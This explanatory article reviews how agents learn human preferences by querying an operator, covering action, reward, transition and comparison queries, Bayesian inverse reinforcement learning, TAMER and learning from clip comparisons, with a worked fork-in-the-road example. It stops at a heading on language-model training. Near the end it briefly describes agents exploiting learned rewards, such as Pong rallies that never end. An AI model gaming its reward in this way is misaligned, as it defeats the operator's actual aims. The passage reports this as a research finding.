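# Asking a human operator what they would do: action queries and reward queries in learning human preferences

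## The questions an agent can put to its operator

A machine that acts on a person's behalf has to know what that person wants, but people seldom spell out all of it in advance. One way for the machine to learn the rest is to ask. Researchers often call the machine the *agent* and the person who answers the *operator*. The agent can ask what the operator would do in some situation, how good a situation is, or what an action would lead to. Every question takes some of the operator's time, and different questions give different information. Researchers disagree about which kind an agent should prefer.

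Much of the work goes back to a 2010 paper by Cohn, Maxim and colleagues, *Selecting Operator Queries using Expected Myopic Gain*, which considers a robotic vehicle whose operator cannot watch it all the time, much less steer it by remote control. The vehicle knows only what the operator has told it about its surroundings and the operator's preferences. The operator could keep adding details, but one who is tired, distracted or busy will not reliably do so unprompted, so the vehicle has to judge when to carry on and when to ask. Asking at every turn would leave the operator with about as much work as driving, but a vehicle that never asks will sooner or later do something that surprises and disappoints the operator.

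Robotaxi companies now use a similar arrangement. Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026) puts about 70 remote assistance staff on duty worldwide at any given time for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one person per 43 cars. The staff answer requests that the cars initiate rather than monitoring them. Waymo's *Fleet response* (2024) gives the example of a car that encounters an odd pattern of traffic cones at a construction site and asks which lane they close. The questions are often multiple choice, according to a company statement in The Autopian's *A Lot of the Reactions to Waymo AVs Using Human Intervention*. Because a question about cones concerns the road rather than anyone's preferences, Waymo is a better example of limited human attention than of preference learning. A Waymo car can also reject the advice, whereas the agent that Cohn and colleagues describe accepts the operator's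 answer even when it conflicts with the agent's own experience, because the agent's goal is to act well according to the operator's view of the world.

### States, rewards and policies

Most of this research uses one mathematical framework, the Markov decision process. At each time step, the agent is in some *state*, which is its situation as the agent represents it. A vehicle's state might consist of its position, its speed and the surface under its wheels. The agent takes an *action*, such as turning left, which causes a *transition* to a new state. Transitions can involve chance. The same turn onto a muddy road might leave the vehicle moving nine times out of ten and stuck the tenth time.

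A *reward function* describes what the operator wants by giving each state a number for how much the operator values it at that moment. Cohn (2016), in *Maximizing Expected Value of Information in Decision Problems*, studies questions about actions in a setting where the agent receives no reward signal while it acts. It can learn about the operator's rewards only by asking, though the word "reward" can suggest that it collects points and learns from them as it goes.

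Each reward covers a single moment, so the agent adds rewards up over time using a *discount factor*, γ, a number between 0 and 1 that shrinks rewards more the further off they are. If r₁ is the reward one step from now, r₂ the reward two steps from now and so on, the total is γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …. With γ at 0.9, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35 percent of its full value; with γ at 0.99, about 90 percent. A *policy* is a rule for which action to take in each state, and the best policy is the one with the highest expected total.

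The *action value*, which the papers write as Q, is the total future reward that the agent can expect from taking a particular action now and acting as well as possible afterwards. An action can have a high value even when its immediate reward is low. For example, mud may be an unpleasant place to be (low reward), but driving into it may still be the best thing to do (high action value) because the road beyond is much shorter. An operator can therefore say that mud is bad and still drive through it without being inconsistent.

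The agent is unsure of the operator's reward function, so it assigns a probability to each of a set of candidates. A year after the first paper, Cohn, Durfee and Singh assumed in *Comparing Action-Query Strategies in Semi-Autonomous Agents* that the agent fully knows how the operator thinks the world works and is unsure only about rewards. In their simulated highway, the agent had to find out which of 1,000 possible reward functions best matched the operator's feelings about colliding with, tailgating and trailing other cars. Planning is much simpler when only the rewards are unknown, because the agent's best policy is the one that would be best if the true reward function were the average of the candidates, weighted by their probabilities.

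For example, a vehicle comes to a fork, where it can take a short muddy road or a long dry one. The agent knows both roads well, but it does not know whether the operator would find a muddy vehicle a serious nuisance or not mind at all. It gives each possibility a probability of one half. The numbers below are action values, so each covers the whole journey from the fork onward.

| | Mud is harmless | Mud is harmful | Average |
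|---|---|---|---|
| Short muddy road | 8 | 2 | 5 |
| Long dry road | 6 | 6 | 6 |

Without asking a question, the agent takes the dry road and expects to get 6. This choice is sensible given what the agent knows, but it is wrong half the time. The agent would switch to the short road and get 8 if it learned that mud was harmless, and would stay on the dry road if it learned that mud was harmful. A question is useful here only to the extent that its answer might make the agent change roads.

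### Four kinds of question

An *action query* asks which action the operator would take in a named state. At the fork, the agent might ask, "The short road is muddy and the long one is dry. Which way would you drive?" Cohn and colleagues, who gave the term this meaning in 2011, have the operator imagine driving the agent by remote control. The state can be the vehicle's present one, one it might reach later, or one it will never reach. ("Suppose you came to a flooded bridge. Would you cross or turn back?") The agent must describe the state in a form the operator can understand. In the highway simulation, a state was a list of 68 features describing lanes and oncoming collisions, and nobody could answer a question about that. They suggest showing a simulated video clip or an annotated picture instead, though their own "operator" was a computed policy that needed neither. Waymo's remote staff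 come close to answering an action query when they propose a path for a car to consider.

In a *reward query*, the agent asks the operator how good a named state or outcome is, such as "From 0 to 10, how good is it to be driving through mud?" The question is about the mud, not the road as a whole. If the operator rates the entire trip instead, the answer is an action value, and an agent that treats it as a reward will make mistakes.

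The reward queries in the early research were also harder to answer than a scale of 0 to 10 suggests. In the 2010 experiments the reward for a state could vary by chance, so a full answer gave a probability for every reward the state might yield. One test used a grid of nine squares where the possible rewards were −10, −2, 0 and 1, and the simulated operator supplied four probabilities for whichever square the agent asked about. Cohn later called the assumption that people can answer such questions perfectly "somewhat unrealistic", which seems to understate the problem. The most similar query in current use is the rating. *Reward Learning from Multiple Feedback Types* (Metz, Geiszl and colleagues, 2025) defines it as a score, from 1 to 10 in the paper's experiments, for a stretch of behaviour up to 50 steps long. The learning program then looks for a reward for each step so that the rewards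 add up to the score.

With a *transition query*, the agent asks how likely each outcome of a named action is: "If I take the muddy road, how likely am I to get stuck?" The answer describes the world, or at least the operator's picture of it. This query would be useless at the fork, because the agent already knows the roads. It is included here because an agent that is unsure of both its surroundings and its operator's wishes has to divide the operator's attention between them. Waymo's question about the cones is similar, but it is about the present state rather than the outcome of an action.

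The last kind, the *comparison query*, asks which of two or more actions or courses of behaviour the operator prefers: "Here are two routes on the map. Which do you like better?" Metz and colleagues allow three answers: the first, the second, or no difference. They describe choosing between two options as an established way to gather human feedback on a large scale, and attribute its popularity to the assumption that people find comparing easier than scoring. In a user study in *Asking Smarter Questions* (2026), people taught a robot to move a mug without tipping it or straying near a laptop or a person. They answered ten comparison queries for each of two tasks. The program revised its estimate of the reward function after every answer, so later questions depended on earlier answers.

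When there are only two roads, an action query and a comparison query are nearly equivalent, and Cohn and colleagues note that an action query can be viewed as a question about a choice. But an action query lets the operator name anything the vehicle could do, including turning round, while a comparison query limits the operator to options the agent has proposed. Those options can, however, be whole routes, which no single action could express.

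### Differences in usage

The papers use different names for these questions, and a few names mean different things in different papers. The name for the human also varies between operator, user, expert and teacher.

"Demonstration" is the most confusing term. In the 2010 paper, a "demonstration request" asks about one action in one state, which makes it an action query. *Designing Robot Learners that Ask Good Questions* (Cakmak and Thomaz, 2012) uses "demonstration query" for a request to show a whole motion. A humanoid robot, Simon, moved its hand to a starting position and asked, "Can you show me how to add salt from here?", and the person then guided its arm through the motion. *Mapping out the Space of Human Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2024) also uses the word for long sequences, such as an entire episode. *Active Imitation Learning via Reduction to I.I.D. Active Learning*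 (Judah, Fern and Dietterich, 2012) had already drawn the contrast, proposing to ask an expert for the desired action at individual states because full demonstrations can demand so much effort. It is more useful to keep "demonstration" for a whole sequence of actions and to call a request for a single action an action query.

"Label" is nearly as ambiguous. In Cakmak and Thomaz's "label query", the robot performs a motion and asks whether it was right, as in "Can I pour cereal like this?" That is closer to a reward query with two possible answers than to an action query. But in imitation learning, where a machine learns to copy an expert, the label is often the expert's action. *Sample-Efficient Expert Query Control in Active Imitation Learning via Conformal Prediction* (2025) uses "expert action label" for what the expert supplies at a single state, so its "expert query" is an action query.

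Cakmak and Thomaz moved away from action queries because a robot arm moves continuously, and it is impractical to ask a person for the motor commands that suit a given arm position. Action queries work when the possible actions are few and the person can refer to each, like left and right at a fork. Cakmak and Thomaz also studied "feature queries", in which the agent asks whether some aspect of a task matters. At the fork, the agent could ask "Do you mind if I get muddy?", which is the one thing it does not know.

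Comparison queries have the most alternative names. They are called "preference queries" in *Asking Smarter Questions* and "best-of-many choice queries" in *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022), where a robot gets a rough idea of the reward function from demonstrations and then refines it with choices. Cohn's "decision queries" are also comparison queries, and their options can be entire policies. In *Active Imitation Learning from Multiple Non-Deterministic Teachers* (2020), a "query action" is the agent's own decision either to ask or to continue without asking, rather than a question about actions.

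### Three positions

The literature contains three positions on what an agent should ask its operator. Cohn and colleagues at the University of Michigan argued in 2011 for action queries, because people find it natural to say what they would do. Those who favour reward queries can reply that the agent lacks the reward function itself, and that an action gives only indirect evidence of it. The third position, which the Michigan group proposed in 2010, favours no kind of question in advance. The agent estimates how much better it would do after hearing the answer to each question it could ask, subtracts a penalty for asking, and asks the question with the best result, or none if the penalty is too high. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) takes a similar approach with assistants that hold several candidate profiles of a user's preferences,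 each with its own probability.

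## The case for asking what the operator would do

In 2010, Cohn and colleagues let their agent ask only about rewards and transitions, and their conclusion mentioned the question "What would you do in state s" as work in progress. A year later they made such action queries the subject of a paper. They made the original case for them in about one sentence, writing that, of the many questions an agent could ask, action queries are "arguably quite natural" for a person to answer.

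Machines had asked people for actions before the Michigan group's work. In *Active Learning for Reward Estimation in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Lopes, Melo and Montesano (2009) let a learner choose the states for which an expert would name an action. In the same year, Chernova and Veloso's *Interactive Policy Learning through Confidence-Based Autonomy* described a simulated car that stopped and asked its teacher what to do whenever it was unsure. The Michigan group added the criterion that a good question is one whose answer should improve the agent's performance from its current state onward.

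"Arguably" is the right word, because the Michigan group did not test the claim. In their 2011 work, a computed policy played the operator, and they left tests with people to future work. Cohn repeats the claim in the 2016 thesis, where a computed policy still gives the answers, and at one point cites Chernova and Veloso for it. But Chernova and Veloso had not tested it either. Their only teacher was one of the two authors, and they too left trials with non-programmers for later. Other groups have since run user studies on questions like these, but the 2011 case rests on reasoning, much of it implicit in how the Michigan group set up the problem.

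### Why the answer should come easily

Someone who drives a machine by remote control constantly chooses actions without having to explain them. Answering an action query takes the same kind of choice, made for a state that the agent describes, whereas answering a reward query means judging reward, which driving never required.

The argument is weaker for systems other than vehicles. Cohn's thesis opens with a web assistant that recommends housing in Boston, which a user would not steer the way an operator steers a vehicle. Cohn imagines the assistant asking whether the user would pay a certain amount more to live on a cul-de-sac, or would prefer one home to another.

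Even for vehicles, the comparison with remote control can count against action queries. In *PAC Apprenticeship Learning with Bayesian Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Bajgar, Gould and colleagues (2025) point out that driving calls for many actions in quick succession, so a person may find it much more natural to drive for a while in a simulator than to annotate many unrelated snapshots. Their agent therefore picks a starting state and requests a whole demonstration from there. Their argument seems right for steering through traffic but less so for a fork in the road, where the driver makes one decision and has time to think. They ran their experiments in small simulated grids, so they have no more evidence about people than the Michigan group had.

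An action query also has few possible answers. On the simulated highway there were three: move left, move right or do nothing. The 2010 questions were much harder to answer because the operator had to give a full set of probabilities, for transitions as well as rewards. The agent treated these figures as exact, so if the operator said 0.9 when the truth was 0.7, the agent would be certain of a wrong number. Cohn and colleagues chose these questions because the agent could easily update on the answers, which made for a cleaner test of their method. They did not suggest that drivers know such probabilities.

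A short list of possible answers also helps the agent, because it has to consider each answer it might hear to judge a question in advance. When the answers are probabilities, there are infinitely many, so the 2010 program used random samples, 200 for transition queries and 500 for reward queries. When the answer is one of three actions, the agent can consider all three.

An operator who names an action also does not have to invent a numerical scale. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives driving as an example of a task where it may be hard to write a reward function that specifies exactly how to trade off competing aims. In the Michigan highway task, the agent knew in advance that driving on the shoulder had a reward of −0.2 and had to learn the other rewards on the same scale. An operator could hardly say whether tailgating deserves −0.1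 or −0.5 without first working out how bad −0.2 is, but could answer "move left" without knowing the scale.

In Cohn's thesis, an agent that asks action queries uses the reward function only to represent the policies it might follow. On that view, asking an operator for a reward is like asking about the agent's internal representation. That goes a little far, since people do have feelings about things like mud, whatever number represents those feelings.

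When operators name an action, they have already done the planning. A driver who picks the muddy road has weighed the mud against the time saved, whereas a driver who rates mud 3 out of 10 leaves that calculation to the agent. This helps only if the driver looked far enough ahead, which the Michigan group assumes, allowing for some noise in the driver's choices.

The case for asking what the operator would do also depends heavily on the agent's purpose. Cohn and colleagues give it the goal of "efficiently mimicking operator teleoperation", and if the agent is supposed to act as the operator would, the operator's own choice is the most direct evidence available. But their experiments score the agent by *policy loss*, which is how much long-term value the operator loses, according to their true rewards, when the agent's policy replaces their own. An agent that turns left where the operator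 would have turned right has no policy loss if both turns are equally good. The agent therefore has to do as well as the operator by the operator's own standards, which is slightly different from mimicking them. Knowing those standards helps, so the agent uses the operator's answers to learn about the reward function.

### From an answer to a belief about rewards

The operator's answer is an action, so the agent needs a rule for inferring rewards from actions. Cohn and colleagues, like Lopes and colleagues before them, take theirs from *Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Ramachandran and Amir, 2007). Inverse reinforcement learning works out rewards from behaviour, the reverse of ordinary reinforcement learning, which starts from rewards and works out how to behave.

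The same behaviour usually fits many reward functions. In an example from Ramachandran and Amir, an expert keeps taking an action that leads by chance to any of three states, and the expert might be trying to reach any of them. Ramachandran and Amir therefore give every candidate reward function a probability instead of choosing one, and revise the probabilities as evidence comes in.

They start with a response model, which gives the probability that an operator with reward function r would name action a in state s:

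P(a | s, r) = exp(α Q(s, a, r)) ÷ Σ exp(α Q(s, b, r))

Q(s, a, r) is the action value, calculated as if r were the true reward function. The sum runs over every action b that the operator could name. The exponential turns each value into a positive weight, and dividing by the sum makes the weights add up to 1. Actions with higher values get higher probabilities, but no action gets a probability of zero. The noise parameter, α, sets how steeply the probability rises with the value.

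Bayes' rule then takes the agent from the answer back to the rewards:

P(r | a, s) = P(a | s, r) P(r) ÷ Σ P(a | s, r′) P(r′)

The agent multiplies each candidate's old probability by the probability of the answer under that candidate, then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

At the fork there are two candidates, each with probability one half. Let α be 0.5. If mud is harmless, the muddy road is worth 8 and the dry road 6, so the weights are e⁴ and e³, or about 54.6 and 20.1. The operator then names the muddy road with probability 54.6 ÷ 74.7, or about 0.73. If mud is harmful, the values are 2 and 6, the weights are about 2.7 and 20.1, and the probability falls to about 0.12.

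| | Operator says "muddy road" | Operator says "dry road" |
|---|---|---|
| Mud is harmless | 0.73 | 0.27 |
| Mud is harmful | 0.12 | 0.88 |

Suppose the operator says "dry road". The agent multiplies 0.5 by 0.88 to get 0.44 for "harmful", and 0.5 by 0.27 to get about 0.13 for "harmless". It then divides 0.44 by the total of 0.57, which raises the probability that mud is harmful from 0.50 to about 0.77. If the operator says "muddy road" instead, the figures are about 0.37 for "harmless" and 0.06 for "harmful", and the probability that mud is harmless rises to about 0.86.

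The answer "muddy road" changes the agent's beliefs more because it would be the worse mistake. An operator who minds mud loses 4 by driving through it, while one who does not mind loses only 2 by going round, so the agent can more easily attribute a needless detour to carelessness.

The agent recalculates the averages using its new beliefs. If the operator answers "muddy road", the short road averages 0.86 × 8 + 0.14 × 2, or about 7.2. This is more than the dry road's 6, so the agent switches to the short road. If the operator answers "dry road", the short road's average drops to about 3.4 and the agent stays with the dry road.

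Each later answer updates the probabilities in the same way, starting from the previous result. Ramachandran and Amir assume that once the reward function is fixed, each choice is independent of the others. This requires an operator who is trying to collect reward, rather than exploring, and whose policy does not change over time. Under that assumption, a second "dry road" at an identical fork would raise the probability of harm from 0.77 to 0.91. That increase looks too large, because a person who hears the same question twice in a row will probably repeat the first answer.

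### What the noise parameter does

If α is 0, the agent assumes that operators answer at random, and it learns nothing. As α grows, the agent becomes surer that the action it hears is the operator's best one. The same answers at the same fork have very different effects:

| α | Probability that mud is harmful after "dry road" | Probability that mud is harmless after "muddy road" |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
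| 0.1 | 0.57 | 0.58 |
| 0.5 | 0.77 | 0.86 |
| 2 | 0.98 | more than 0.99 |

If the agent trusts the operator completely, a single slip could make it rule out the true reward function for good. With a finite α, a slip only makes the true candidate less likely, and later answers can raise its probability again. A little noise can even be useful. Lopes and colleagues note that an expert who sometimes takes a second-best action gives the learner a ranking of the actions, while a perfect expert would show only which one is best.

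If α is very low, the agent takes the dry road even when the operator says they would take the short, muddy one. At α = 0.1, for example, that answer raises the muddy road's average value only to about 5.5, which is still less than the dry road's 6. The agent switches to the muddy road only if α is above about 0.21. At lower values, neither answer can change its choice, so it has no reason to ask.

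The agent's starting probabilities, or *prior*, can have the same effect. Suppose α is 0.5 again, but the agent begins 90 percent sure that mud is harmless. It asks, hears "dry road", lowers that probability to 73 percent, and drives into the mud. This is the right decision given its beliefs, but it isn't what the operator would do. The prior therefore needs some care. Ramachandran and Amir suggest treating all rewards within some range as equally likely when the agent knows nothing. They suggest other priors for tasks where most states hardly matter, or where a few goal states matter a great deal.

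The designer usually picks α as well. Bajgar and colleagues assume that the agent knows α, which they say is the usual practice. Cohn and colleagues set it to 40 for the highway task. They wanted the agent to tolerate an occasional inconsistent answer, because their computed operator was often slightly suboptimal for its own rewards. In 2010 they had assumed that the operator always acts optimally according to at least one of the candidates.

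The formula multiplies α by the action values, so the effect of α depends on how large those values are. If every value at the fork were ten times as large, α would have to be 0.05 to give the same probabilities. The highway agent's α of 40 therefore does not mean that it trusted its operator eighty times as much as the agent at the fork did. Lopes and colleagues similarly note that rescaling a reward function leaves the best policy unchanged but changes how likely each answer is.

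This response model is still standard. Bajgar and colleagues use it, as does *Q-based Variational Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026). Both write β where the older papers write α or η. *Showing versus Doing*, on teaching by demonstration, divides the action values by a parameter λ, so a large λ means a careless operator.

### Copying the answers instead

An agent can also ignore rewards and learn to do what the operator said. Chernova and Veloso's car works this way. Its policy is a *classifier*, a program that learns from examples how to sort new cases, in this case states into actions. At each step the classifier proposes an action with a confidence score. The car takes the action if the confidence is high enough and the state is close enough to one for which it already has an answer. Otherwise it pauses and asks the operator what to do. The classifier learns from the operator's action,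 and the car moves on. The operator can also correct a mistake afterwards by saying what the car should have done.

In a simulation of highway traffic, the car learned to drive without collisions, in roughly the lanes the teacher preferred. This took about an hour and a half and 703 single actions from the teacher, including 300 before the car began choosing when to ask. When the car relied on requests without corrections, it stopped asking after 504 actions but was still in collision 1.9 percent of the time.

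The Michigan experiments used at most seven questions, but the comparison is unfair. The Michigan highway agent could simulate the traffic in advance and had a list of candidate reward functions that was certain to include the right one, while Chernova and Veloso's car had neither advantage.

Copying is attractive because the agent needs no list of candidate reward functions, no model of how the world responds and no α. It also saves a lot of computation, because an agent that infers rewards has to work out action values for each candidate before it can interpret one answer. Copying can work even when no reward function that anyone would list explains the operator's habits.

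But the copying agent does not learn why the operator chose as they did. Suppose that after hearing "dry road" at the first fork, the vehicle reaches a second fork where the dry road is so long that it is worth only 3. The muddy road is still worth 8 if mud is harmless and 2 if it is not. A copying agent may well take the dry road again, because the two forks look alike. An agent that puts the probability of harm at 0.77 values the muddy road at 3.4 and takes it. If later answers raised that probability above five in six, it would take the dry road instead. It can make either choice without asking about the second fork.

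Ramachandran and Amir argue that a reward function is usually the most compact description of a task and the easiest to carry over to a new setting, because the agent can compute a new policy when its surroundings change. Lopes and colleagues add that a learner that has inferred the reason for a behaviour need not be built like the person who demonstrated it. For example, a vehicle with better tyres than the operator's could use the operator's preferences about mud and still choose a different road.

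Copying can waste questions, too. In 2010 Cohn and colleagues gave the example of a state in which every action leads to the same next state. A copying agent that lacks confidence there will stop and ask, although the answer cannot matter. Chernova and Veloso describe a similar problem. When there is an obstacle ahead and open space on both sides, people sometimes go left and sometimes go right, for no particular reason. The examples then conflict, the classifier never becomes confident, and the car keeps asking. Chernova and Veloso extended their program to record a choice between equally good actions. The response model needs no extension because it gives equally good actions equal probabilities, so a mixture of lefts and rights suggests that both are fine.

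Chernova and Veloso also acknowledge that their car can only be as good as its teacher. An agent that infers rewards can do better. Bajgar and colleagues note that a noisy expert sometimes picks a worse action, while an agent that has learned enough about the expert's rewards can pick the best one every time. But the agent may infer the wrong rewards. If the operator avoids the muddy road only because they mistakenly believe it floods, the agent may conclude that the operator dislikes mud, and then avoid mud everywhere.

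The operator answers the same question whether the agent copies the answer or infers rewards from it, so even if people find action queries easy, that is no reason to prefer inferring rewards to copying. There is also an obvious objection to using action queries to infer rewards. An agent that is trying to find out how much the operator minds mud could simply ask for a rating, which a copying agent would have no use for.

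## The case for asking how good an outcome is

Another advantage of asking for a rating is that the operator does not need to know how to do the task. Knox and Stone (2009), in *Interactively Shaping Agents via Human Reinforcement*, give the example of flying a helicopter in simulation. A person without training cannot fly one well enough to demonstrate, and would not know how to answer if the agent asked, "What would you do here?" They may still be able to judge how well the agent flies it.

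### Recognising a result and producing one

*Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling* (Leike, Krueger et al., 2018) bases a research programme on this difference. It assumes that for many tasks people can evaluate an outcome more easily than they can produce the right behaviour. It accepts that judging a bare yes-or-no answer may be as hard as working it out, although judging becomes easier again when the agent also has to explain its answer. The fork in the road is another exception, since an operator who can say which road is better can take it. The fork example therefore makes questions about outcomes look less useful than they are.

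*Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (Christiano, Leike and colleagues, 2017) describes training a simulated one-legged robot to do repeated backflips, landing upright each time. Few people could steer the robot through a backflip, and it is unclear how anyone would write a reward function for one by hand. The researchers instead watched pairs of short clips and picked the better clip in each pair, making 900 comparisons in less than an hour.

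An agent that learns from evaluations can also become better at the task than its operator. In *Deep TAMER* (Warnell, Waytowich and colleagues, 2017), nine people each spent 15 minutes watching an agent play the Atari game Bowling and signalling how good or bad its play was. Six of the agents came to play better than their trainers, and the other three played about as well. Each trainer's score came from only two games, which is a low standard to beat, but the agents' average score was also higher than a professional game tester's.

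Warnell and colleagues argue that an agent learning from demonstrations usually cannot outperform the demonstrator. An agent that infers rewards can do better if the operator is merely careless. It will struggle if the operator does not know that a good strategy exists, because an operator who is unaware of a shortcut behaves the same way as one who dislikes it.

The underlying problem is working out which earlier actions led to a good or bad result, which Leike and colleagues call the credit assignment problem. An operator who names an action has to solve it, at least roughly. That saves the agent work, but they see it as a burden on the operator and a limit on what the agent can achieve. Which view is right depends mostly on whether the operator or the agent is the better planner.

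A rating is also more direct evidence about what the agent does not know. At the fork, the answer "dry road" left the agent only 77 percent sure that mud is harmful, and even that depended on an assumption about how reliably the operator picks the better road. The agent would learn which candidate is right from a truthful rating of mud, even if the operator is bad at choosing roads. It would still need a model of the person to interpret a rating such as "3 out of 10", but a rough model would be enough with only two candidates.

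Finally, the agent can reuse what it learns about rewards. Leike and colleagues separate what the agent should achieve from how it should achieve it, so that a designer can later switch to a more capable agent and keep the same learned reward. An agent that infers rewards from the operator's actions has the same advantage over one that copies those actions, if it infers the right rewards.

### Paying to see a reward

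*Active Reinforcement Learning* (Krueger, Evans and colleagues, 2020) studies the most literal kind of reward query. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent sees a reward after every action. Here it sees the reward only if it asks, and each query subtracts a fixed amount from its total. Rewards it doesn't see still count, so it aims to maximise the sum of all its rewards minus the deductions for queries. One of the paper's examples is a clinical trial, in which the reward is how well a patient does and measuring it requires an expensive test.

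The argument begins with a repeated choice among options whose average payoffs are unknown to the agent, known as a multi-armed bandit. Suppose a vehicle makes the same trip every day by one of several roads, and the operator will rate a trip if the vehicle interrupts to ask. The best plan is to ask for some number of days and then never ask again. If asking is not worth the interruption today, the vehicle will have no new information tomorrow and one fewer trip on which to use the answer, so asking will not be worth it then either.

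The penalty for each rating slows learning as well as adding to the total loss. Without a penalty, the vehicle loses very little by trying a road that is almost as good as the best one, but with one, it loses the full penalty each time it asks for a rating to tell two nearly equal roads apart. In the worst case, the total loss grows with the two-thirds power of the number of rounds, compared with the square root when there is no penalty. Over 10,000 rounds, those are about 460 and 100, ignoring constants.

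Calculating exactly when to stop asking is hard. An agent that judges each question as if it were the last will usually stop too early, because a single rating seldom changes which option looks best. Krueger and colleagues propose a rule of thumb for looking further ahead. The agent estimates how many ratings in a row it would need to bring the second-best option level with the best. If that would take three ratings, and each one subtracts 2 from the agent's score, the agent keeps asking only if its expected loss from settling on the current best option, multiplied by an adjustable factor (here 1), is more than 6. In simulations this rule never quite beat the other methods, but its performance held up better across different deductions per rating.

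When actions lead from one state to another, some states are not worth asking about. Every game of chess starts from the same position, so knowing how good that position is cannot change how anyone plays. Krueger and colleagues tested this with a long corridor that splits only at the end, so that only the last two states matter. Agents that estimated the value of asking about each state separately did better because they did not waste questions on the corridor. In a plain chain of ten states, the same agents earned more reward than others but asked so many questions that the penalties for asking left them worse off overall. When the penalty for each question was high, an agent that never asked did remarkably well.

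These were small simulations in which a program supplied the rewards, so they are evidence about how to ration reward queries, not about whether people can answer them. The agent could ask only about what it had just done, a restriction that Krueger and colleagues think is natural when the person can see things missing from the agent's description of the state. For example, an operator sitting in the vehicle can consider the smell of the actual mud when rating it, but would have only the agent's description if asked about hypothetical mud.

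### Approval and disapproval

People seldom give each other numerical feedback, but they often say "good" or "no". The Bowling agent learned from signals like these, using an extension of TAMER ("Training an Agent Manually via Evaluative Reinforcement"), a method that Knox and Stone introduced in 2009. In Knox and Stone's experiments, a trainer watched the agent on a screen and pressed one key to approve and another to disapprove. These signals are the best-known case of people teaching a machine by evaluating it, though they are not strictly answers to queries, because the agent did not ask for them.

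The program predicts what signal the trainer would give for each action in each state. When a signal arrives, the program moves its prediction towards that signal. It then takes the action with the highest predicted approval. If the trainer presses nothing, the prediction stays the same, because the trainer may have stopped paying attention.

Reaction time complicates human feedback. In one test, a simulated car had to rock back and forth to get out of a valley, and the program chose a new action about every 150 milliseconds, which is faster than anyone can react. The program therefore treated each key press as a response to what the car had done between 0.2 and 0.6 seconds earlier, and divided the credit among the actions in that period.

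Knox and Stone also had nine people train agents to play Tetris. By the third game, the agents were clearing about 66 lines per game on average, while most of the published methods that learned from the game's score had cleared almost none. But the best of those methods went on to clear hundreds of thousands of lines after thousands of games. Most of the human trainers stopped by the fifth game because they did not think they could improve their agents any further.

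The TAMER agent does not add up the approval it expects to receive later. *Facial Feedback for Reinforcement Learning* (2020) describes this as setting the discount factor γ to 0. This would be a bad mistake with a real reward, because the vehicle would never cross mud to reach a better road. Knox and Stone defend it for TAMER by arguing that trainers think about an action's long-term effects before they press a key. Knox, Taylor and Stone conclude in *Understanding Human Teaching Modalities in Reinforcement Learning Environments* that human feedback is more like an action value than a reward.

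In the fork example, an operator who dislikes mud but thinks the short road is worth it will press "approve" as the vehicle turns onto the muddy road. The vehicle should learn that the turn was a good choice, not that mud is desirable. If it treated the approval as a reward and added it to the benefits of arriving early, it would count those benefits twice. It might also drive back to the fork to earn the approval again.

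TAMER therefore only partly supports reward queries. It shows that people without technical training can teach by evaluating, but they seem to evaluate actions together with their consequences. If so, their approval is harder to reuse than a reward. If the short road later becomes much longer, the old approval is out of date, but a rating of the mud itself is still correct. Knox and Stone also suspected, but had not tested, that trainers raise their standards as the agent improves, so the same action earns less approval later.

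Demonstration is sometimes a better way to teach than evaluation. When Knox and colleagues had 16 students teach two simple tasks both ways, demonstration produced better agents on both, although the difference almost disappeared when comparing only the results from the method each student used second.

### Comparing two stretches of behaviour

Christiano and colleagues showed people two clips of an agent's behaviour, each one or two seconds long. The person could prefer either clip, call them equally good, or say they could not compare them. The program discarded the pairs people could not compare and used the other answers to learn a reward for every step. An ordinary reinforcement learning program then trained the agent to collect those rewards, and the agent's new behaviour supplied new clips to compare.

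To learn from the answers, the program needs a choice model. Let R₁ be the sum of the predicted rewards in the first clip, and R₂ the sum in the second. Then

P(first clip preferred) = exp(R₁) ÷ (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂))

This is the Bradley–Terry model, which dates from 1952. It has the same form as the response model for action queries, but it uses the total reward within the clip instead of the action value, so anything that happens after the clip ends does not count.

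For example, suppose the program currently predicts rewards of 1, 0 and 1 for the three steps of the first clip, and 0, 1 and 0 for the second. The sums are 2 and 1, and their exponentials are about 7.4 and 2.7, so the predicted probability that the person prefers the first clip is 7.4 ÷ (7.4 + 2.7), or about 0.73. If the person picks the second clip, the program raises the predicted rewards for steps like those in the second clip and lowers them for steps like those in the first. It fits the rewards to all the person's answers together, so that the whole set of answers is as likely as possible.

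People occasionally press the wrong button even when one clip is obviously better. Christiano and colleagues therefore assume that 10 percent of answers are random. In the example, this changes the probability to 0.9 × 0.73 + 0.1 × 0.5, or about 0.71. The probability can never go above 0.95, however bad the other clip is, which limits how much one slip can distort the rewards.

The formula depends only on the difference between the two sums. If the program added 5 to every reward, clips of equal length would get the same probabilities. The agent can therefore learn from a comparison only which clip is better, while it can learn from a rating whether a clip is any good.

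Comparisons are also difficult when the options are nearly the same. *Asking Easy Questions* (Bıyık, Palan and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a robot that asks whether it should reach for a plate at 4.9 or 5.1 metres per second. The paper lets people answer "about equal" and adds a number to the choice model for the smallest difference that a person can notice. When that number is 1, the model predicts that people will call two equally good options "about equal" 46 percent of the time. If the rewards differ by 4, this falls to about 4 percent. The agent can then learn from an "about equal" answer that the rewards are probably close, and the person doesn't have to guess.

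In experiments by Christiano and colleagues, simulated robots trained with 700 human answers per task learned nearly as well as robots that received the true reward. The Atari results, with 5,500 answers per game, were more mixed. In Q\*bert the agent never got past the first level, possibly because short clips of that game are confusing. When the program asked all its questions at the start of training, the Pong agent sometimes learned to avoid losing points but not to score, so rallies went on almost for ever. An agent that pursues a learned reward will look for any behaviour that scores highly, including behaviour that nobody has judged, so the questions have to continue as its behaviour changes.

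Each comparison also carries little information. In *Training Robots with Natural and Lightweight Human Feedback*, Bıyık notes that comparisons and ratings are easier to give than demonstrations, but warns that a robot may need many more of them.

### Feedback in language-model training

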